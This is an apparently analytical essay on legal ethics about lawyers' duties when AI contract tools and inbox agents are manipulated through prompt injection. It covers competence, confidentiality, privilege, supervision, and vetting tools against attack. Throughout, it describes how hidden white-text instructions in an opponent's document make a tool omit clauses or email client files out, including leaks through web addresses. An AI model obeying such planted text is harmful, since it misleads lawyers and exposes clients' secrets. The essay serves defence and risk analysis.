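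Six weeks later Judge Spader had to decide what to do about Elliott, who had hidden instructions in his own filing. In a passage Berman reproduces, the judge wrote that a framework for catching unreliable output "does not, by its nature, reach a filer who manipulates the input". The law firm Jones Walker recommends that every AI policy distinguish between unreliable output and manipulated input.

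Spader was explaining why the rule didn't cover Elliott, and was not judging a lawyer whom a filing had deceived. For the deceived lawyer the gap is real but narrower, because some manipulated outputs do fail an ordinary check:

| What the planted text makes the tool do | Would checking the output reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misquote a clause | Yes, if the lawyer looks up the clause | Nothing further needed |
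| Leave out the liability cap | No, because everything on the list is accurate | Reading the draft, or comparing it with the last one |
| Call a harsh indemnity clause standard | Only if the lawyer forms an independent view of the clause | Comparing it with similar deals |
| Email the client's papers to the seller | Only after the harm | Human approval before sending |

Alabama recommends running AI-generated factual summaries "against the underlying source documents", but the direction of the check matters. Tracing each item on the list back to the draft would not turn up the cap. To find it, the lawyer has to start from the draft and check whether each change appears on the list, which takes longer and removes much of the reason for using the tool.

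The Connecticut rule has the same limit. If a research agent leaves out an unfavourable fact on an outsider's instruction, the lawyer can verify every citation it supplied and still file a misleading brief, because the AI never "produced" the missing fact. Meeting the verification requirement would not be enough, however, because the filer also represents that they have made diligent efforts to comply with the Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and a competent lawyer does not rely only on a summary for the facts of a case.

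Lawyers are beginning to pay more attention to incoming documents. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* added inspection of filings and discovery for invisible text to "every litigator's review checklist" after Elliott. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addresses the related question of whether competence and diligence require a lawyer to identify misstatements in an opponent's court filing. That proposal concerns opponents who failed to correct their own AI's mistakes, but a lawyer who reads a filing closely enough to find those mistakes is also less likely to depend on a manipulated summary of it.

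### Do legal tools need less checking?

Opinion 512 may give the buyer's lawyer a defence. It states that a tool designed specifically for legal practice, or for a discrete legal task, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The Mississippi Bar repeated the passage word for word in its Opinion 267 of November 2024. In an ABA example close to the buyer's case, a lawyer with many long contracts to summarise may test the tool on a smaller set and, if the summaries are accurate, may not need to review all the rest by hand.

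The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls the passage wrong. Vendors often change their models, interfaces and safeguards, so a tool that worked well last week may not work as well today. The ABA calls these tools "a rapidly moving target", and Opinion 512 cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research products hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Those figures describe 2024 products and are a poor guide to current error rates, but they were also a poor reason to relax verification in 2024. The article also objects that the contract example ignores the stakes, the consequences of a missed provision, and whether the sample resembles the rest of the contracts.

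A defender of the ABA can reply that the passage is more cautious than its critic allows, since it uses the word "may" and requires a reasonable basis for reliance. Lawyers have long relied on samples in large document reviews because reading everything is sometimes too expensive. If every AI summary needed a full manual review, clients would pay for the work twice. The critic also accepts that tests on a subset can support "limited triage or first-pass review" and that lawyers should verify according to risk. For ordinary errors, the two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much weight to give past experience.

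Neither side discusses how an attacker can make sampling unreliable. Sampling works when the errors in the sample resemble those in the rest. Suppose a seller hands over 500 contracts and plants an instruction in the one it most wants the buyer to overlook. A lawyer who tests the tool on 25 contracts chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of including that one. The other 95 percent of the time, the lawyer sees only how the tool handles clean contracts. Even for ordinary errors, 25 perfect summaries are less reassuring than they look, since a tool that gets 11 percent of contracts wrong would still pass such a test about one time in twenty.

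Using a specialised legal tool doesn't solve the problem either. PromptArmor's researchers manipulated Vincent, an assistant built for lawyers. A legal product may well be better at finding cases and still follow instructions hidden in white text.

The ABA's reduced-verification passage is defensible for documents from the lawyer's own client or for low-stakes sorting, but it is a weak defence when the document comes from somebody who would benefit from a bad summary. A lawyer who relied on the passage in good faith before the attack was widely known should still get some credit for following the ABA's advice, at least when the sanction is decided.

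### Is it incompetent to use a tool with an incurable flaw?

Some would say that the buyer's lawyer should never have used the tool at all. They would argue that competence includes understanding a tool's risks, and that nobody knows how to make language models reliably ignore planted instructions. A lawyer who doesn't understand this risk is incompetent, and one who does knows that any document from the other side could turn the tool against the client. Either way, the lawyer should have kept the seller's draft out of the tool.

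A lawyer can be competent to use an AI tool even if nobody can cure its vulnerability to deception. Lawyers may use email, which has no such cure either, and partners delegate contract review to associates whom a clever opponent could fool. Rule 1.1 requires what is reasonably necessary for the representation, which may be a way of working that limits the damage from a flaw nobody can remove. The opinions all start from the premise that lawyers may use AI. Oregon has issued one on using AI agents to sign up new clients, where nearly all the input comes from strangers. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the practice "warrants close oversight", not that lawyers must avoid it.

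Judge Spader's own practice supports the same conclusion. In the decision sanctioning Elliott, he disclosed that he had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling on prompt injection and Westlaw's AI features to check his authorities. He evidently thought he could condemn the attack and still use a tool exposed to it, as long as a person remained responsible for the result.

Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) offers a better test, which is to weigh the security risks of a general-purpose language model, including prompt injection, against its benefits for each use, and to consider whether a narrower tool would do the job. For traffic video, for example, a system that only recognises licence plates may be a better choice than a general model. The buyer's lawyer could similarly have used ordinary document-comparison software, which marks every difference between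 two drafts and follows no instructions in either. It would have marked the new cap and probably the hidden note.

The lawyer's failure to make such an easy check is harder to defend than the decision to use AI. The lawyer could reasonably use the tool for a first list of changes, but needed to read the draft or run a comparison before giving advice, because the seller had a reason to hide the cap and controlled the file.

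The argument against any use succeeds for some arrangements. California tells lawyers not to deploy an agent that can send client information outside the firm on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". A firm fails that test as soon as it switches on an agent that processes strangers' email, searches client files and sends replies unsupervised, even if no one attacks it. Disciplinary counsel would need to prove only that the lawyer used the agent without available controls, not that the technology is unfit for lawyers.

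### What a careful lawyer could have known, and when

The authority must judge the lawyer on the facts as they stood at the time, so the date of the incident is important. Public warnings are older than most of the ethics opinions. *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023), posted on Willison's software blog on 1 March 2023, described an attack in which a web page turned Microsoft's chatbot into a tool for extracting a visitor's personal information. Willison wrote that letting chatbots take in text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble".

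A month later MIT Technology Review brought the attack to a wider audience. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had put white text on his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. An AI-generated biography later credited him with many awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". The article also explained that an email with a hidden prompt could make an assistant send the attacker personal information from the victim's other emails. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, acknowledged that there was "no silver bullet".

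In August 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about it the same month. By December 2025, when David C published his advice, researchers had demonstrated the Copilot leak and the Vincent attack. Elliott followed in August 2026, and vendors soon wrote about the case for their legal customers, including Thomson Reuters in *When a filing says one thing to the judge*.

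Security specialists therefore knew of the problem in early 2023, but Comment 8 doesn't require every lawyer to read what specialists read. A small firm that used a chatbot to summarise documents in 2023 could plausibly have missed the problem, but a large firm that was building its own tools that year, with security staff who should have known OWASP's list, could not. By the end of 2025, any lawyer about to connect an agent to a mailbox should have come across the risk while doing the study this requires.

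California and Washington both expect lawyers to reassess their tools after buying them. A firm that chose a tool reasonably in 2023 may therefore have been careless by 2026 if nobody had reviewed it since.

### Vetting a tool before using it

No bar has published a procedure for vetting AI tools against planted instructions. The general duties in the Washington, Alabama and California guidance, applied to this attack, suggest taking the steps in the following order. The early steps come before talking to a vendor, because the right questions to ask depend on the lawyer's work.

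1. Decide which tasks the tool will do and who writes the documents it will process. A client's old leases carry less risk than a seller's new draft. "We'll use it for general productivity" is a poor answer, because nobody can choose controls for a task that nobody has named.

2. Find out everything the tool takes in. This may include hidden text, metadata, quoted emails, images, and web pages it opens by itself. A vendor who replies that the tool "only reads what you give it" has missed the point, since the buyer's lawyer gave it the seller's draft.

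3. Ask what happens to suspicious text before it reaches the model, and whether the lawyer sees a warning. Talk of encryption and "enterprise-grade security" answers a different question, about who can get at stored data. California says that reasonable efforts to protect confidences require more than "generalized marketing assurances", and the same caution makes sense here.

4. Ask how the vendor tested the product against planted instructions, on which version, and whether the testers could change their wording after a failure. A low hallucination rate is no answer, because it comes from documents that nobody had tampered with. Nor is a bare blocking rate.

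5. List every action the tool can take without a person's approval, and switch off those the task doesn't need. Be wary of "there's always a human in the loop" if the human sees a draft email but not its attachments.

6. Test the tool on the firm's own material. Take a closed matter with the client's information removed, add a note in white type telling the tool to omit a clause, and run the same request with and without the note. A successful vendor demonstration on the vendor's own documents is a poor substitute. Passing the firm's test proves only that these particular notes failed, but if the tool obeys one of them, the firm knows not to rely on its summaries of an opponent's documents.

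7. Write down how lawyers must check the output for each task. For an opponent's contract, that could mean a comparison with the last draft and a full reading of the changed clauses. "Lawyers must review all AI output" is the usual policy, and the buyer's lawyer could have followed it by checking the eleven items.

8. Establish what the vendor logs, how long it keeps the logs, and whether it will tell customers about newly discovered flaws. If the answer is to contact support after an incident, the evidence may be gone before anyone asks for it.

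9. Set a date for the next review, and bring it forward if the vendor changes the model, adds a feature such as web access, or the firm wants to use the tool for something new. A certificate from the year of purchase shows only that somebody once looked at a product the firm may no longer be using.

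## Were client confidences reasonably protected?

A lawyer who carefully vets an AI tool can still expose a client's secrets through it. In the agent version of the contract example, the seller receives the buyer's emails about the most it would pay, along with the returned draft. The buyer will complain that the lawyer broke Rule 1.6, which contains two duties with different tests.

### Revealing information and failing to protect it

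Rule 1.6(a) forbids a lawyer from revealing information relating to the representation unless the client gives informed consent, permission to disclose is implied by the representation, or an exception in paragraph (b) applies. Rule 1.6(c), which the ABA added in 2012, requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of that information, and unauthorised access to it. Paragraph (a) doesn't mention reasonable efforts, so if it covers a leak by a manipulated AI tool, good precautions may not be a defence.

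A complainant relying on paragraph (a) would probably cite the Washington Supreme Court's *In re Geoffrey Colburn Cross* (2021). Cross had defended Vickers against criminal charges after an all-terrain vehicle accident. When the injured passenger later sued Vickers, Cross gave the passenger's lawyer a declaration about why Vickers had not sued the manufacturer. Cross did not realise that the rules protected this information, so the hearing officer called the disclosure negligent and recommended a reprimand. The disciplinary board called it knowing and imposed a nine-month suspension. The court upheld the board because a conscious choice to disclose is "knowing" even if the lawyer misunderstands the rule. Potential harm was enough, even though the passenger's side lost the motion that the declaration supported.

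In its AI opinion, the Washington State Bar Association cites the case for the broader proposition that a lawyer who intentionally does something that reveals information can violate Rule 1.6 even without intending to reveal it. Taken literally, this would cover a lawyer who clicks "send" without knowing that the agent has attached the buyer's emails.

The facts of *Cross* don't support going that far. Cross knew what he was disclosing and to whom, and was mistaken only about the law. The ABA's sanctions standards, which the court applied, define knowledge as conscious awareness of "the nature or attendant circumstances of the conduct", and a lawyer who doesn't know about the attachment lacks that awareness. The court also quoted earlier cases that found knowledge where the lawyer "should have known" of the adverse consequences, and that passage is more dangerous for lawyers. Disciplinary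 counsel could use it against a firm that read a warning about exactly this attack and then let an agent send email unsupervised. Negligence is still the more natural charge. The same standards define it as failing to heed a substantial risk that a reasonable lawyer would have heeded.

### Does only the result matter?

Under Comment 18 to Rule 1.6, a leak "does not constitute a violation of paragraph (c)" if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. LLRX's claim that confidentiality depends on the result conflicts with this comment as a test for discipline. The claim is right about the client, whose secret is lost even if the lawyer made reasonable efforts.

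LLRX's list of central questions includes whether the lawyer evaluated the risk, limited the agent's authority, configured and monitored the system responsibly, and responded properly afterwards. Nobody could answer these questions by looking only at the result.

Paragraph (a) is better read as governing disclosures the lawyer chooses to make, and paragraph (c) as governing those the lawyer fails to prevent. A defender of the claim could reply that Comment 18 protects the lawyer only under paragraph (c), which leaves paragraph (a) as strict as ever. But the comment expressly includes inadvertent disclosure "by the lawyer". If every such disclosure also violated paragraph (a), a lawyer who had taken every reasonable precaution would still face discipline, and the comment would offer almost no protection. No ruling has yet addressed a subverted tool, so this reading remains an argument from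 the text.

California's wording is closer to LLRX's position. Its Rule 1.6 has no equivalent of the ABA's paragraph (c) and rests on a statute requiring lawyers to preserve client secrets "at every peril to himself or herself". Even so, the State Bar of California describes the duty as one of reasonable efforts when lawyers use AI.

### From encrypted email to AI agents

Comment 18 gives a non-exhaustive list of five factors for judging whether efforts were reasonable: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, what those safeguards would cost, how hard they would be to implement, and how much they would hamper the lawyer's work for clients.

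The ABA's ethics committee applied this approach to email in Formal Opinion 477R. In 1999 the committee had resisted concluding that lawyers might have to encrypt email, but *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (Colorado Legal Ethics, 2017) reports that it accepted in May 2017 that they sometimes must. The committee set no fixed list of security measures, so lawyers have to weigh the factors for each kind of communication. In *Cybersecurity and the lawyer's duty*, Chandler writes that Michigan lawyers may not need to encrypt a scheduling email, but that sensitive matters, and information the client has asked them to keep confidential, call for more protection.

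That way of sorting works for email because someone who intercepts a message gets only that message. But when an agent reads a stranger's note about moving a meeting, the note may contain nothing confidential, yet an instruction inside it could send the agent searching through a merger file. For an agent, the first factor therefore depends on the most sensitive information it can open. Encryption doesn't help much, since the agent has permission to read the decrypted files.

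The likelihood of disclosure is harder to estimate, and a measured attack rate is weaker evidence of it than it seems. But LLRX quotes Anthropic's advice against using Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, "to manage or take actions involving sensitive information". A lawyer who ignored such a specific warning would struggle to argue that the risk was remote, at least if the warning covered the version in use.

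Safeguards vary widely in cost and difficulty. Turning off automatic sending may take a minute in a settings menu, while giving an agent separate permissions for every matter may take a small firm weeks. Comment 18's final factor is how much a safeguard interferes with representing clients, for example by making an important piece of software too hard to use. Few lawyers could serve clients without email, but most could manage without an inbox agent, so a lawyer can't easily defend an unsafe agent by arguing that the safe version was inconvenient.

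On these factors, the buyer's lawyer probably failed to take reasonable precautions if the agent could open the price emails and send its reply without approval. The information was about as sensitive as any in the deal, the seller had a motive to manipulate the agent and controlled the file, and a simple setting would have blocked the email. The case would be much closer if the lawyer had limited the agent to the seller's draft, required approval for every message, and lost the information through an undisclosed flaw in the vendor's software.

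Comment 18 lets a client change the standard by requiring special security measures or giving informed consent to weaker ones. A line in the engagement letter about the firm "using AI tools" is unlikely to count as informed consent to the risk that a stranger could manipulate those tools to reach the client's emails.

### California's limits on agents

The State Bar of California considers a tool's access as well as its autonomy when it addresses confidentiality. It distinguishes among tools that work only on what the lawyer gives them, tools connected to other applications and data, and agents with continuing access and freedom to act. Its concern is that an agent's access may include email, document systems and client files, so a bad configuration can expose privileged material or carry information from one client's matter into another's.

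Lawyers must evaluate and limit what an agent can open, and make sure appropriate monitoring and access controls are in place. California bars lawyers from letting an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, including through automated messages, filings and data transfers.

The guidance doesn't specify when the human review has to happen. A firm might argue that a partner's weekly look through the sent folder is enough, and could point out that the same document is more explicit about court documents, requiring lawyer "review and approval" before anything goes to a court. This argument might work for an automatic acknowledgement with fixed wording and no attachments, if a lawyer has reviewed the template. It is weak for a reply that an agent composes from client files, because the seller would have the buyer's highest price days before the partner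 reviewed the email.

Monitoring has the same limitation. An agent can send an email in a second or two, so an alert that it has suddenly searched forty matters may come too late to stop the first leak, though it may prevent another. Monitoring is therefore useful alongside access limits and prior approval, but it is a poor substitute for either.

### What the main restrictions cost

LLRX recommends read-only access where possible, separate storage for confidential files, and human approval for consequential actions. It doesn't discuss the cost of these safeguards, which Comment 18 makes a factor in whether a lawyer's efforts were reasonable.

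Read-only access means the agent can open messages and files but cannot send, delete or change anything. The lawyer must still send the replies, file the emails and update the calendar, which was much of the work the agent was supposed to take over. The restriction also has to cover web requests, because an agent that can open any web address can leak information by putting it in the address. The reported Copilot leak shows that data can leave without anyone pressing "send". A read-only tool can also still produce a slanted summary.

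Separating matters means that an agent working on the buyer's purchase can open only the files for that purchase. Someone has to set the permissions and update them as people join or leave the matter. Emails about different matters arrive together, so the firm must sort them before the agent sees them. The firm also can no longer ask one agent to find a useful clause in any earlier deal, which is one of the better reasons to have such an agent.

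In the contract example, separation by matter would not have protected the buyer, because the price emails and the seller's draft belong to the same matter. The firm would also have needed a separate tool to analyse what the seller sends, with no access to what the buyer tells its lawyer. This is a greater burden than separation by matter, since a useful review of the draft may depend on knowing what the buyer wants. The lawyer could, however, give the tool a short list of issues to look for and leave out the price.

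If a lawyer's agent drafts 60 replies a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds, approving every reply before it is sent takes half an hour a day. The greater danger is that the lawyer will stop checking after several hundred harmless drafts. A firm can reduce the burden by requiring approval only for messages that contain attachments, quote from a client file, or go to a new address. The approval screen should show the full recipient list and the attachments.

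Deleting old material costs less than any of these measures. Chandler recommends disposing of files promptly and confidentially when their retention period ends, because a firm cannot leak files it no longer holds. The firm can move closed matters that it must keep into an archive that the agent has no permission to open.

These restrictions work only if ordinary software enforces them outside the model. A standing instruction to the agent never to open another client's folder is only text in the model's input, and the attacker can add text there too.

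### An inbox agent over a year

A firm of 20 lawyers whose agent reads 40 outside messages per lawyer on each of 250 working days would receive 200,000 such messages a year. Under LLRX's formula, the chance of at least one successful attack, *P*, is about 63 percent if there are *n* = 10,000 hostile attempts and each has a *p* = 0.01 percent chance of success. For this firm, 10,000 attempts would be one in every 20 outside messages, which seems high. If one in 2,000 were hostile, *n* would be 100 and *P* would fall to about 1 percent.

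| Hostile attempts in the year | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because, when *p* is small, *P* is approximately 1 − e^(−*np*), which depends on the product *np*. A filter that is ten times better only offsets ten times as many attempts. The firm doesn't control *n*, and attackers can send email for almost nothing.

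These figures depend heavily on the formula's assumption of independence. If all 10,000 messages use the same wording, and the tool responds to that wording in the same way every time, the chance of any success is 0.01 percent instead of 63 percent. With 50 different wordings it is about 0.5 percent. These lower chances are less reassuring than they seem, because a wording that works once will work in every message that uses it, so the expected number of successful attacks is still one.

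A persistent attacker, by contrast, makes the risk higher than calculated. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to double the chance of the next. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the chance had stayed the same. A seller with one valuable deal at stake has more reason to persist than someone sending the same trick to thousands of firms.

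The firm has more control over what a successful attack can reach than over whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the agent can open all 400 of the firm's current matters and faces 100 independent attempts in a year, each with a probability *p* of success of 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 percent, and if one success exposes everything, the expected number of exposed matters is 0.095 × 400, or 38. Better screening that cuts *p* to 0.01 percent reduces this to about 4. If the firm keeps the original screening but restricts the agent to one matter at a time, the expected number is about 0.1.

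This comparison wrongly treats all matters as equal. One takeover file may be worth more than the other 399 together, in which case the firm should keep the agent away from that file. Restricting access also doesn't protect the client whose matter the attacker reaches. But the estimate for better screening depends on *p*, which nobody knows very well, whereas the limit on access holds even if *p* is ten times worse than the vendor believed. A lawyer defending the firm's efforts would much rather produce a record of permissions than a vendor's estimate.

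It may make sense for a firm to spend on screening first, because the vendor does most of the work, and screening protects every client at once without making the agent less useful. If the tool handles only low-stakes material, screening may be enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable efforts. If the agent has access to the whole mailbox, the firm would need a good reason not to narrow that access as well.

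### Does the client lose privilege?

Attorney-client privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality. It applies to confidential communications between lawyer and client made for legal advice, and it keeps them out of evidence. Rule 1.6 covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source. A client can waive privilege by voluntarily giving a communication to an outsider. If the seller obtains the buyer's emails and the deal later leads to a lawsuit, the seller may argue that the buyer waived privilege over them.

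Theft doesn't usually waive privilege. In *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Dean*, decided by the federal district court in Arizona in 1993, someone had leaked a federal agency's internal memo about suing the state's governor, Fife Symington, to the Washington Post. The agency had marked every page "Confidential", limited copies to senior officials and lawyers who needed them, and investigated the leak without finding the source. Symington argued that the security was so good that the leak must have been deliberate. The court refused to draw that inference and upheld the privilege, but it put the burden on the agency to show that it had not waived it.

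The court relied partly on *Berkley*, a 1979 Minnesota case about documents that a company accused a former employee of stealing. The company had to show that it restricted the documents to employees who needed them and either kept them apart from ordinary papers or clearly marked them as confidential. LexBlog cites *Dukes v. Wal-Mart* for the general rule that privilege survives only "where reasonable precautions have been taken against eavesdropping or theft". Mandelbaum Barrett PC's *When the Breach Hits the Docket* applies these cases to hacked law firms and concludes that a breach does not automatically waive privilege, provided the firm keeps treating the documents as confidential and acts to limit the damage.

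A firm that kept its matters separate would have useful evidence for both the privilege dispute and the disciplinary case. A firm that gave an agent access to every file would find it harder to prove that it restricted documents to those who needed them.

The seller might answer that nobody stole anything, because the buyer's own agent sent the emails from the lawyer's account. On that view, the leak is an inadvertent disclosure, like a lawyer attaching the wrong file. The explanatory note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 502* (2012) describes three approaches that courts had taken to such mistakes. Most found waiver only if the party had been careless and had failed to ask for the material back promptly. A few found waiver only if the disclosure was intentional, and a few found it after any disclosure.

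Rule 502(b) adopts the majority approach, under which an inadvertent disclosure does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. But the current text, reproduced in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it does not cover an email to the seller during contract negotiations. State law will often decide the matter instead, even in federal court, if the claims arise under state law. Some states' rules are broader. The Tennessee Courts' *Article V. Privileges*, for example, sets the same conditions without limiting them to disclosures in a proceeding.

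Rule 502(b) would apply if a subverted tool sorted documents for a federal lawsuit. For example, an opponent's old email in the client's files might contain an instruction to mark the whole thread as not privileged, and the firm might then hand over the thread. Under the explanatory note, using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as a reasonable step, depending on the circumstances. The firm doesn't have to review the documents again after production, but it must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. A lawyer can get firmer protection under Rule 502(d), which lets the court order that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege, however careless they were.

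Courts can disagree about what was reasonable even on identical facts. In *Harleysville*, an insurer put its claims file on a file-sharing site, where anyone with the link could open it. *Privilege Waived as to Unprotected Information on File Share Site* (eDiscovery Law) reports that the first judge found the insurer had waived both privilege and the protection for material prepared for litigation. *Decision Reversed* (Nelson, 2017) reports that a federal judge overturned that ruling in October 2017, treating the disclosure as inadvertent. Giving an AI agent excessive permissions is a similar mistake, and a firm shouldn't assume that a court would be as lenient about it.

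The seller could also argue that the buyer lost privilege before the attack, when its lawyer first gave the emails to an AI tool. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), the court held that privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. According to King & Spalding, the judge added in a footnote that the defendant had waived any privilege in what he typed by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. But as Inside Privacy's *AI and Legal Privilege* explains, no lawyer took part in those exchanges and the tool was a public, non-confidential version. The case is therefore a poor fit for a law firm using a product under a contract that keeps client data confidential, though a better one for a lawyer who pastes client emails into a free chatbot.

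### What the recipient must do

The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4 Respect For Rights Of Third Persons* requires a lawyer who receives a document, and knows or reasonably should know that it was sent inadvertently, to promptly notify the sender. If the seller planted the note without telling its lawyer, that lawyer might open the returned draft and find the buyer's private emails about price. No buyer's lawyer would send those on purpose, so the seller's lawyer must notify the buyer's lawyer.

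The duty may end there. The comment in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 4.4. Respect for Rights of Third Persons* leaves to other law whether the recipient must return the document and whether the sender has waived privilege. But Arizona also requires the recipient to preserve the status quo for a reasonable time so that the sender can act, according to *Receipt of Inadvertently Transmitted Documents*. Under the D.C. Bar's version of the rule, a lawyer who reads the material in good faith before learning of the mistake may keep and use it.

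Rule 4.4(b) fits the attack less well if the seller receives the emails directly and passes them to its lawyer, because the seller is then the sender and acted deliberately. The New Hampshire comment also expressly does not address documents that a sender may have obtained inappropriately. A lawyer who planted the note can't rely on that gap, because Rule 4.4(a) forbids obtaining evidence by methods that violate another person's legal rights, and deceit is misconduct in any case.

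Staying silent about leaked material is risky even for a recipient who did nothing to cause the leak. In *Harleysville*, the first judge ruled that the insurer had waived privilege, but still sanctioned the defence lawyers for not telling the insurer's lawyer what they had found. The judge who reversed the waiver ruling also considered the lawyers' conduct unethical.

These rules bind lawyers, and a thief outside the case has no reason to follow them. Mandelbaum Barrett points out that a court cannot use Rule 502 to recover documents from a hacker, but can bar the parties from using leaked material and require them to certify that they haven't used it. Such orders help in litigation, where the main danger is that the other side will put the documents in evidence. They do much less for the buyer in a negotiation, because once the seller has read the buyer's highest price, it can hold out for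 it without citing the emails.

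## Who had to supervise the tool?

Several people at the buyer's law firm may have contributed to the leak of the price emails, including a partner on the deal who assumed someone else had checked the agent's reply. Under Rules 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, each lawyer's responsibility depends on how much authority they had and what they knew at the time.

### Managers, supervisors and subordinates

Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of lawyers, and Rule 5.3 that of nonlawyers such as paralegals and IT staff. Under both rules, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has, in the words of the Kansas Courts text, "measures giving reasonable assurance" of proper conduct. A lawyer with direct authority over someone must make reasonable efforts to ensure that person behaves properly. A managing partner who has never heard of the buyer's deal can therefore breach the rules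 by leaving the firm without an AI policy. If the firm has a good policy, the deal partner can still breach the rules by ignoring it.

Under Comment 3 to Rule 5.1, informal supervision and periodic review can be enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers. New York's versions of both rules go further than the ABA's by placing duties on the firm itself as well as on individual lawyers.

These duties concern the supervisor's own efforts. It is harder to hold a lawyer responsible for what somebody else did. Under the wording of Rule 5.3(c) that the American Bar Association (2022) publishes, a lawyer answers for a nonlawyer's act, if the act would have broken the rules had a lawyer done it, only when the lawyer:

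- ordered it;
- ratified it, knowing of the specific conduct; or
- was a manager or direct supervisor, knew of it while there was still time to avoid or reduce the harm, and failed to take reasonable remedial action.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* (2024) applies the same test to a manager or supervisor who knows of another lawyer's violation. Ratification requires knowledge of the specific conduct, so a deal partner who approved the agent's reply without knowing about the attachments did not ratify the leak. A partner who noticed the attachments before the reply went out and let it be sent would be responsible.

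Under Rule 5.2, a subordinate lawyer, such as an associate, must follow the conduct rules even when acting on instructions, but has some protection if the supervisor reasonably resolved an arguable question of professional duty. The Oklahoma Bar Association explains that the supervisor's answer must be "reasonable, logical and sensible". The State Bar of California applies the rule to AI, saying that a subordinate must not use an AI tool in a way that violates the subordinate's own duties, whatever the supervisor says, and must exercise independent judgment about whether a particular use would do so.

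### Is an AI agent a nonlawyer assistant?

In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". Unlike "assistants", "assistance" can include software, so some lawyers think the new title supports treating an AI agent as something the rule requires them to supervise.

The title is weak support for applying the rule to software. The text still refers to "a nonlawyer employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer" and to "the person's conduct", and lawyers do not employ software. A more ordinary explanation for the change is that firms had begun to send work to outside companies. The comment in Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* extends managers' duties to nonlawyers outside the firm who work on its matters. The ABA's comment gives an internet storage service as an example, and there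 the lawyer supervises the company, not its servers. California and Oklahoma still have "Assistants" in their titles, so the argument from the title does not apply in those states.

Ethics committees have nevertheless reached different answers. The Alabama State Bar says AI is "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant" and that lawyers should supervise it much as they supervise paralegals and law clerks. It says they should also define in writing what an agent may do by itself and regularly audit its activity logs.

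The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) concerns chatbots that talk to the public and sign up clients. It applies Rule 5.3 mainly to the company supplying the chatbot. It says the lawyer should check the vendor's references, credentials, security policies and hiring practices, and consider confidentiality terms. NWSidebar reads the opinion as requiring lawyers to supervise the service provider, not to treat the agent as an assistant. That reading fits most of the opinion, but a later passage relies on the same rule to call it "prudent" for a lawyer to approve the agent's own actions. Rule 5.3 would be an odd basis for that advice if it covered only the vendor.

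Under the supervision section of ABA Formal Opinion 512, managers should set policies on AI, and supervisors should see that lawyers and nonlawyers follow the conduct rules when they use it. This includes training. The opinion doesn't call AI itself an assistant. For outside suppliers, it draws on earlier ABA advice on outsourcing, and Oregon's list of vendor checks closely follows it.

California instead treats supervising an AI tool as part of the duty of competence. A footnote in its 2026 guidance says that this duty "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents", and it distinguishes this ordinary sense of "supervise" from the specific duties in Rules 5.1 to 5.3. The guidance on those three rules is about people who use AI, as are the changes that the State Bar of California proposed in June. Those changes would have managers adopt AI policies and have lawyers instruct their human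 assistants in using the technology. The wording of the amendments is not final, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists another consultation on them, open until 12 January 2027.

Other bars avoid classifying AI as either software or staff. The North Carolina State Bar's *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024) puts AI "somewhere between" ordinary office software and nonlawyer support staff. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, have one guideline for "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" and another for agents.

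### Who faces the charge

The precautions are similar under every view. The choice of rule mostly affects whom disciplinary counsel would charge and how that lawyer could respond.

| View of the agent | Closest guidance | Lawyer most exposed | Would a reasonable system of oversight help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonlawyer assistant under Rule 5.3 | Alabama State Bar | Managers, and whoever directly supervised the agent | Yes, because the rule requires only reasonable efforts |
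| A product whose supplier the lawyer supervises under Rule 5.3 | Oregon State Bar, for the most part | Whoever chose and monitored the supplier | Yes for the choice of supplier, but not for careless use afterwards |
| A tool that a competent lawyer supervises under Rule 1.1 | State Bar of California | The lawyer who used it for the client | Only as evidence that the lawyer was competent |

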